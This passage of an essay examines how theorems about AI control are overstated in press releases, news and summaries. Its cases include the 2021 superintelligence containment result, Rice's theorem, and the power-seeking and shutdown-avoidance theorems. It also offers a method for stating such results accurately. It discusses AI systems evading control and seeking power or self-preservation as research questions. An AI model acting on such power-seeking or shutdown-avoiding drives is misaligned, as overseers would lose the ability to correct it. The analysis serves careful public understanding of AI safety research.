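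The headline in the table comes from Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, which follows the release closely for much of its length. Its reporter also emailed Alfonseca, whose answer is the best short summary of the result in the coverage quoted here. He added that an AI as capable as a person would also be impossible to control fully, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. By that standard, billions of people are already uncontrollable, which is probably not the sense readers took from the headline. He also said that if nobody builds such systems, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

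CSER published its reply 45 days after the release, partly for a practical reason. Many popular summaries presented the paper as showing that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER argued, people would have to take resources away from formal verification and AI safety research. An exaggerated warning could therefore discourage research that might reduce the danger.

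CSER partly blamed the paper, whose conclusions it called "not clearly explained". CSER's own explanation repeats the paper's overstatement of Rice's theorem by describing it as covering "any particular property" of a program.

### Where exaggeration enters

Scientists often blame journalists for this kind of drift, but in this case the strongest wording was already in the release. Research on health news suggests that this is common. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper in one of three ways:

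| Exaggeration | Share of releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gives | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger conclusion about humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Causal claims were rated on a seven-point scale, with "Drinking wine is associated with cancer" low, "might increase" higher, and "increases" at the top. When a press release contained an exaggerated causal claim, the odds of one in the news were about 4.3 to 1, compared with about 0.2 to 1 when it didn't, an odds ratio of 20. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about humans.

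Copying from press releases is a likely explanation for these figures. According to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, journalists who have to write more in less time routinely reuse material from releases, often without enough independent checks. But the figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be easier to exaggerate, and a scientist who overstates a result to the press office may do the same to a reporter.

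Exaggerated press releases weren't clearly more likely to get news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 per cent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The gap was also about 7 percentage points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The data for causal claims are compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 22-point gain, so a modest benefit is still possible. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats put reporters off. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim got coverage 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those without one, though few releases had caveats.

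Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) later repeated the comparison on releases from 2014 and 2015, in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. Their study was also observational, so it can't settle whether releases cause exaggeration in the news. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported fewer causal overstatements in press releases after the 2014 study. This is encouraging, but the timing alone doesn't show that the study caused the improvement.

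None of this research covers theorems, and it's a guess that findings about medical press releases apply to computer science ones. Sumner and colleagues took each paper as the baseline, so their method would also miss exaggeration in the paper itself, which they warned can occur. The press release headline "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines" is only a little stronger than the paper title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Authors who want accurate coverage could start by making their own titles accurate.

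### A theorem that persuades colleagues

Technical readers can also read too much into a theorem. Turner and colleagues' paper on optimal policies, which proved that most reward functions in certain models favour keeping options open, became useful for persuading machine-learning researchers. One safety researcher told Turner in an online exchange that they had often pointed colleagues at DeepMind to it, especially those working on reinforcement learning. For that audience, a formal paper from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was a much better reference than Omohundro's informal essay on the same idea. The researcher also thought the paper helped convince people in the field that alignment is hard.

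It's reasonable to give specialists something they can check. But they may accept the informal thesis because the theorem is correct, even though the disagreement is about whether the theorem supports the thesis. Turner was less impressed by the work's usefulness. He asked whether anyone could imagine looking back and concluding that alignment would have gone unsolved without it, and thought this sounded unlikely.

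He also came to distrust the first paper's framing of the problem. On his website, TurnTrout, he introduced the sequel on retargetable agents by calling the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He wrote that the first paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as a trained agent's goal, and he added disclaimers to the paper. He thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided, and whenever he imagined posting the sequel, he felt that doing so would "just make it worse".

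Turner shared it anyway. He considered the sequel better than the first paper for explaining the concern to machine-learning researchers, because it might apply to realistic agents. He remained proud of the first paper and thought it well written within its scope. He once approved of its gloomier tone about artificial general intelligence, but in September 2024 he added that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem.

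The sequel's abstract ends with the possibility that some training procedures will eventually produce agents that "seek power over humans". The theorems don't establish the "over humans" part, because power in them means an agent's ability to achieve goals, regardless of who else is present. The abstract hedges with "suggest" and "may", but a summary can easily drop those words.

#### A dispute over a summary

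A similar argument arose over a public article that explained the power-seeking theorems to newcomers. A critic objected that the theorems are weaker than they first appear. They prove only that an agent picked in a certain way from a large collection will probably seek power, not that any given agent probably will. For comparison, nine in ten possible four-digit codes start with a digit other than 1, but this doesn't mean that nine in ten people have such a code, because many choose their year of birth.

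The article's author and the critic agreed that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem comes closer to a claim about particular trained agents, though the critic pointed out that it still depends on counting goals. Much of the remaining disagreement was about terms, such as whether an agent with a different reward function is still the same agent. The author invited corrections, and the critic offered to add a short caveat to the article. This is about as well as such a dispute can go, but it depended on a reader who knew the proofs and an author willing to change the text.

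### "No proof that it can" and "proof that it can't"

In 2024, the press reported the message of Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* as being that there is no proof that AI can be controlled. This describes the evidence accurately, but a hurried reader can easily mistake it for the claim that there is proof that AI can't be controlled. The lack of a proof doesn't show that a claim is false. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is unproven but may still be true.

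This mistake is especially easy to make because Yampolskiy does hold the stronger view, as the last word of his title shows. Readers who make it are right about his opinion but wrong to treat a gap in the evidence as a formal proof.

### Old theorems as news

In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published a Russian-language article headlined *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). A second version of the headline on the same page drops "absolutely" and has scientists declaring safe AI impossible. The article attributes the finding to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gives no author, title or date.

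The study appears to be a 73-year-old paper, Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). The article later describes Rice's theorem and dates it to 1953, and the paper, which proved the theorem, appeared that year in the same journal. It doesn't discuss AI, a term not yet coined, and states the theorem for sets of whole numbers that a program can list.

Rice followed the theorem with a caveat: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." CSER made essentially the same point in 2021, but the October article omits it. The article correctly states that no program can check arbitrary code, then concludes from this that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular system.

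Special methods may still be hard to find. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, observes that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work, but can mostly only watch the inputs and outputs of neural networks. That is a good reason to worry about verifying modern AI, but it comes from experience with neural networks and does not depend on Rice's theorem.

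#### The travelling salesman

The October article has a second argument, based on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a number of cities. It says 20 cities can be visited in 2.4 quintillion possible orders and that trying them all would take 77 years, which implies about a billion orders a second. For 30 cities, it gives 8.4 quadrillion years. These times depend on computing speed, so unlimited computing power would remove the limit, but the article presents it as one that would remain.

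Nobody needs to try every order, either, because a standard method builds long routes out of the best short ones. It takes roughly *n*<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, or less than half a second at the same speed. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so the method becomes impractical for large enough *n*, but Computational Complexity notes that today's tools can often solve practical cases of such problems or come close. It describes a proof of this kind of hardness as "a starting point to try other approaches". The October article also eventually explains that delivery companies find nearly ideal routes in seconds.

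The article's AI safety example is even weaker. It claims that checking every combination of six safety settings with ten options each would take enormous computing power. That is a million combinations, which a computer making a billion checks a second would finish in a thousandth of a second. Each safety check could take far longer than measuring a route, but then the difficulty would come from the check itself, not the number of combinations.

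#### The halting problem against the singularity

A month earlier, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) had used the halting problem for nearly the opposite purpose, arguing that Turing's 1936 proof makes a truly all-powerful digital mind impossible. It presents this as refuting the "technological singularity", which it describes as the idea that self-improving machines will eventually solve every problem. The Ukrainian article relays a report by RBC-Ukraine, which cites the science site Futura.

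The theorem rules out a machine that correctly answers every question about every program, but a superintelligence doesn't have to be able to do that. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition, an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A machine could meet that definition without being able to solve the halting problem, which people can't solve either. Similarly, a chess program can beat every human player without being able to work through every possible game.

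In 2021 the halting problem supported headlines that people couldn't control a superintelligence, and in 2026 it supported an article that treated the singularity as refuted. Turing's theorem alone implies neither conclusion. The first needs the premise that control requires a checker that is right about every program, and the second needs the premise that a singularity requires machines that can solve every problem. Both premises set a standard of perfection, the first for the people's checker and the second for the machine, and the theorem shows that neither can meet it.

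The September article also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no AI could fully check another AI and guarantee its safety in all conditions. Readers are told that mathematical limits protect them from an all-powerful machine and prevent anyone from guaranteeing that a less powerful one is safe.

### A warning without a theorem

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on the social network X that people might lose control of superintelligence. His warning followed the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, but he didn't cite any theorem about control. In the Newsweek article *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) reported that Wang wrote it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever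 better successors. Wang said the same of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field.

Wang's wording makes it clear that this is a judgement, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a theorem, but they also can't refute it by finding a faulty premise, as they could with a formal argument. Its weight depends on his understanding of the technology and his interests. He has an insider's knowledge of the field, but he also runs AI at a company trying to build superintelligence, and he said he was proud of the safety efforts he and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made there. His warning is also conditional. He said this path is not inevitable and urged the industry to take a different one, so "fully unconstrained" is as important to his claim as "arbitrary" is to the theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues.

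The headline called the warning "dire", but Giella began by reporting only that humans "might lose control" of AI.

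## Stating a formal result to non-specialists

Anyone explaining a theorem about AI to people without the mathematical background has to decide what to leave out. Studies of how readers react to equations, stated uncertainty and warnings about AI offer some guidance, but none tested whether readers understood a theorem, so applying their findings to one involves some guesswork.

### Equations and uncertainty

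Readers may think better of a claim just because it comes with mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research described in two published abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there, but it raised the rating by an average of 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

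The gain was 6.6 points among the 84 participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields, such as education. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology showed no gain from the equation, and the 16 with medical degrees were too few to draw a conclusion from. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read fewer.

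Eriksson didn't test why this happened, and the result may not apply to valid theorems, since the equation in the study was nonsense. But many journalists and officials have degrees in the fields where the equation had an effect. If they react the same way to the words "mathematically proved", those words will make any claim near them more persuasive. Writers should therefore use them only for the statement the proof establishes, not for conclusions someone draws from it.

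Writers may also leave out conditions for fear of losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested a similar fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text with a number in it, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

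| | Number only | Number and range | Number and vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague statement reduced trust in both the number and its source, but the range had no statistically significant effect on either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website saw an article about unemployment, and a range reduced neither kind of trust. The word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, apparently because readers saw little uncertainty in it.

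A theorem has conditions instead of a margin of error, and stating conditions may affect trust differently from stating a margin of error. If the pattern does carry over to conditions, "this applies to a checker that must judge every possible program" should reduce trust less than "experts caution that the result has limitations". The first statement is also much more informative.

### What specialists know and like

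Specialists in AI often don't know the ideas behind the theorems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew at least a fair amount about it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) Yet 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of them must have accepted the idea without knowing what the term meant, so a writer can often describe the idea and leave out the term.

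People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried may read more about safety. Only about 10 per cent of those invited took part. Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, which barely changed their views. A vivid story about the near future had much the same effect as a magazine article that never mentioned existential risk.

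Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate introductions to AI safety. The respondents preferred technical pieces written by machine-learning researchers. They complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted empirical evidence. They tended to dislike Carlsmith's long argument about power-seeking, so a careful, step-by-step argument isn't enough to persuade this audience.

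But the ratings measured how much people liked a piece, agreed with it and learned from it, not whether it changed their minds about risk. A piece can score well by leaving out claims its readers would dispute. One commenter pointed out that the favourite, a series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk.

### Whether arguments change minds

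Ratings from the general public may reveal even less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each participant read one argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity and rated how compelling it was. The polls used ten real arguments, none of them a theorem. One, set out in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build highly competent AI agents without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. An eleventh argument, included as a decoy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

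The decoy ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates of the risk. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged. One participant in the polls rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. The polls were small and not carefully analysed, but they are a good reason not to treat readers finding an argument convincing as evidence that they understood it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), an older test of essays about AI risk, found little evidence that any essay was more persuasive than the others.

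Long discussion doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of debate in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the other group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

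The worried group and the sceptics could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. One difference was that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast anything, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. A proof makes only one step of an argument certain, so a clearer account of the theorem would probably not persuade sceptics like these, but an experiment that supports a linking premise might.

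People new to the subject are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin raised objections. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event, and their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

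The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity, but they didn't test whether anyone understood the arguments better. The study also had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Still, if newcomers do respond most, the arguments are most likely to change the minds of the readers least likely to notice a missing assumption.

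### The dispute over analogies

Some people who want to warn the public prefer short analogies and stories to careful statements. The *AI safety arguments competition*, which offered $20,000 in prizes, received one suggestion that compared people who trust advanced AI to preserve humanity with an ant colony that trusts property developers to preserve its nest. The developers don't hate ants, but they want the land. Supporters of this approach worry most that the argument will never be heard, because politicians and voters are busy and most will never read about a theorem.

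The ant analogy is memorable and explains how something could destroy people without hating them. But it leaves its assumptions unstated, so someone who remembers only the analogy can't tell which points to question. It assumes that AI will be as far ahead of people as developers are of ants, that it will want what people need, and that it won't care about people. It also leaves out that people build AI systems and have some say in what they do, whereas ants didn't build the developers.

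Commenters on the post by Gates and Burns debated the milder technique of starting with uncontroversial points and letting readers work out the implications. One was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments for their persuasiveness at all, because a technique that works equally well for false claims gives nobody a reason to believe a true one. Another replied that nobody had suggested saying anything untrue, and would be happy for opponents to use the same technique. The reply is fair about the order of points, but a writer who leaves out an assumption that the conclusion needs denies readers the chance to reject it. Leaving it out is also bad strategy, because a critic can then discredit the claim just by quoting the theorem, as CSER did in 2021.

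Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a separate objection to dramatic stories, that they distract people from the harm AI already does. According to a summary by DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the US and the UK, and concern about current problems remained high even after people had read dramatic warnings. This answers the objection, but the stories could still mislead people about the long-term risk.

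In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for campaigners to talk less about extinction. They argue that messages about extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their advice may well suit a campaign, but it doesn't help someone explain a theorem about shutdown, because the theorem isn't about any of those subjects.

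The dispute rests on the assumption that accuracy drives readers away, but there is little evidence for this. Field's vivid story did no better than the magazine article, and in research on health news, press releases with caveats got no less coverage than those without. The best evidence for the assumption comes from an early round of the AI Impacts polls, in which counterarguments appeared under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk and only 7 raised it. But the estimates that fell had depended partly on people not having heard the counterarguments.

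### How Pérez-Acle explains a theorem

An analogy can also include the condition a theorem depends on. Pérez-Acle's paper shows that no checkable rulebook can certify every safe program. To explain this, Pérez-Acle describes a plan that reads "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". Opening the safe is forbidden, so the plan is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Anyone who could certify every harmless plan could therefore recognise every unsolvable puzzle. Unlike the anthill, this story has the same structure as the proof, so readers who doubt the conclusion can look for a faulty step.

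The paper puts a short passage in italics before each formal statement, which explains in everyday words what comes next and why it is plausible. Readers who prefer to skip the mathematics can follow these passages instead. Three images recur, each tied to one technical idea:

- A receipt stands for a certificate, which is quick to check but may take forever to find.
- A smoke alarm stands for a procedure that confirms a property. If it rings, the property holds, but its silence proves nothing.
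- A kettle stands for the halting problem. Waiting can confirm that it boils, but not that it never will.

A glossary gives a plain definition of each image, with a warning that the images are only aids to intuition. The warning is needed because real smoke alarms go off when someone burns toast, whereas the procedure that the alarm stands for never gives a false alarm. The kettle image is riskier. Pérez-Acle correctly states that no procedure can predict for every plan whether it will stop, but then says of the kettle that "nothing confirms that it never will" boil. Anyone can see that an unplugged kettle will never boil, and people can prove that many programs never halt. A reader who remembers the kettle but forgets the word "every" will wrongly conclude that no program can be proved never to halt.

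Before the proofs begin, the paper also says that it does not claim that finite rules are impossible, that AI agents now in use fail, that harm has any particular probability, or that gatekeeping is hopeless. A hurried reader could easily think it makes any of these claims. The introduction discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, but it states that no theorem depends on them, so an objection to the comparison does not affect the proofs.

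Later, three questions help readers decide whether the theorems apply to a given system:

1. Can the agent submit programs in a language that can express every computation, with no fixed limit on running time?
2. Is the rule about what a program visibly does, and not about its text?
3. Must every rule come with evidence that a machine can check?

If any answer is no, at least some of the impossibility results may not apply, and Pérez-Acle explains what changes in each case. Few papers make their linking premises this easy to check. But Pérez-Acle reports no test of whether readers understood the explanations, so the case for copying them rests on their logic.

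### Writing the statement

Someone summarising a theorem can combine these methods into a short procedure. One example is Santos-Grueiro's theorem about testing, which a careless writer might summarise as "tests can't show that an AI is safe".

1. Name what is impossible, for whom and in which cases. The theorem is about an evaluator who sees only how a system behaves in a finite set of tests, and what the evaluator can't do is identify the system's aims.
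2. State the main assumption in the same sentence. "If systems with different aims would behave identically in every test, an evaluator who sees only the test results can't tell which aims a system has." People tend to repeat single sentences, and a condition in the next paragraph may not travel with them.
3. Say what remains possible. Tests can still catch bad behaviour, and a system's internal activity or training may provide evidence about its aims.
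4. Keep the theorem and the forecast apart. The theorem doesn't give the chance that a system which passes its tests has bad aims. If the writer has an estimate, it belongs in a separate sentence that names whose estimate it is.
5. Ask a reader to restate the result, and correct the text if the answer is wrong.

When a theorem has several assumptions, the main one is usually the linking premise that critics dispute most. For the power-seeking theorems, this is the premise that counting possible goals shows which goals an AI system will probably have. The summary "most goals favour avoiding shutdown" omits this premise, and most readers will take it to mean "most AI systems will avoid shutdown".

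The fourth step is easy to get wrong because questions about possibility and probability sound alike. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates the difference with a die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one side with a star. If someone asks whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because four sides may have one. An impossibility result often establishes that a certain kind of inspection can't reveal what is on some of the sides, without showing that those sides have stars.

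For the fifth step, questions with known answers are better. Asking whether the text was clear or convincing isn't enough, since the argument about music did well on that measure. After reading about the testing theorem, a reader should be able to say that tests can still reveal an unsafe system, that the theorem doesn't give the probability that a system is unsafe, and what would have to be true for the theorem to apply to a particular system.

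A handful of readers can reveal the most common misreadings. If 30 per cent of people would misread a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of five readers will do so is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 per cent. A specialist should also read the text, because people outside the field can restate a sentence accurately without noticing that it is false.

### One result at three lengths

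Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. This result is a good test of the procedure because many summaries have got it wrong.

#### A headline

> No safety checker can be right about every possible program

This wording covers what fails and in which cases, and it is true without further qualification. It is too short to cover what remains possible, but "every" at least suggests that a checker may be right about some programs.

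Headlines often misstate the result as "Scientists prove that nobody can control superintelligent AI". The proof rules out a perfect checker, but people can control a system without one. The headline also leaves out the premise that a superintelligence must be able to run any program.

The more careful-sounding claim "No algorithm can detect every harmful program" is also false in the model. An algorithm can detect any harmful program by running it in isolation until it reaches the harmful step, but no algorithm can also confirm that every harmless program is harmless.

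#### A paragraph

> Computer scientists have proved that no automatic checker can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The proof sets no limit on the programs' memory or running time. People can still show that a particular program is harmless, refuse to run programs they can't clear, or restrict what a program is able to do. Some researchers expect a superintelligent AI to be impossible to check because it would need to be able to run any program. That is a prediction about engineering, which other researchers dispute. The proof doesn't show how likely AI is to cause harm.

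A typical wrong version reads: "Researchers have shown that it is impossible to know whether an AI is dangerous. A superintelligence could run any program, so no algorithm could predict what it will do, and containment can never work. The smarter the machine, the worse the problem becomes."

Its first sentence changes "no checker works for all programs" to "no program can be checked". The second states the disputed premise as fact and turns a method that can't always work into one that never works. The last sentence has no basis in the proof, which doesn't measure intelligence and in which the troublesome program has only two lines.

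#### A policy briefing

A briefing has to connect the result to a decision. Suppose officials are considering a rule that every AI developer must use software that approves all harmless systems and rejects all harmful ones:

> No software can meet this requirement for every possible program if programs have unlimited memory and running time, as Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021. Real computers have limits, so a complete check is possible in principle, but it could take far longer than anyone can wait. The rule could instead require developers to reject any system that their software can't clear. This would exclude some harmless systems, and the department should ask which useful ones are likely to be among them. The rule could also require limits on what a system may do and for how long, or proof of one specific property, such as that the system stops when an operator sends a signal.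 Each of these options is achievable for some systems but leaves some risks uncovered. The proof doesn't show how likely any AI system is to cause harm. For that, the department needs other evidence, such as tests, incident reports and expert judgement, and it should record whose estimate it uses.

The proof rules out a universal checker, but engineers can still verify particular programs. This briefing would therefore be wrong if it said, "Mathematicians have proved that nobody can verify AI, so the department should stop funding verification." The proof also doesn't establish that the government must ban advanced AI, as some readers might conclude. There may be good reasons for a ban, but they would have to include an estimate of the risk and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which the proof doesn't provide.

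An adviser could also understate the result by telling the department to ignore the proof because it applies only to imaginary computers with endless memory. An exhaustive check of a real computer would take far too long, so officials who took this advice could adopt a rule that no developer can follow.
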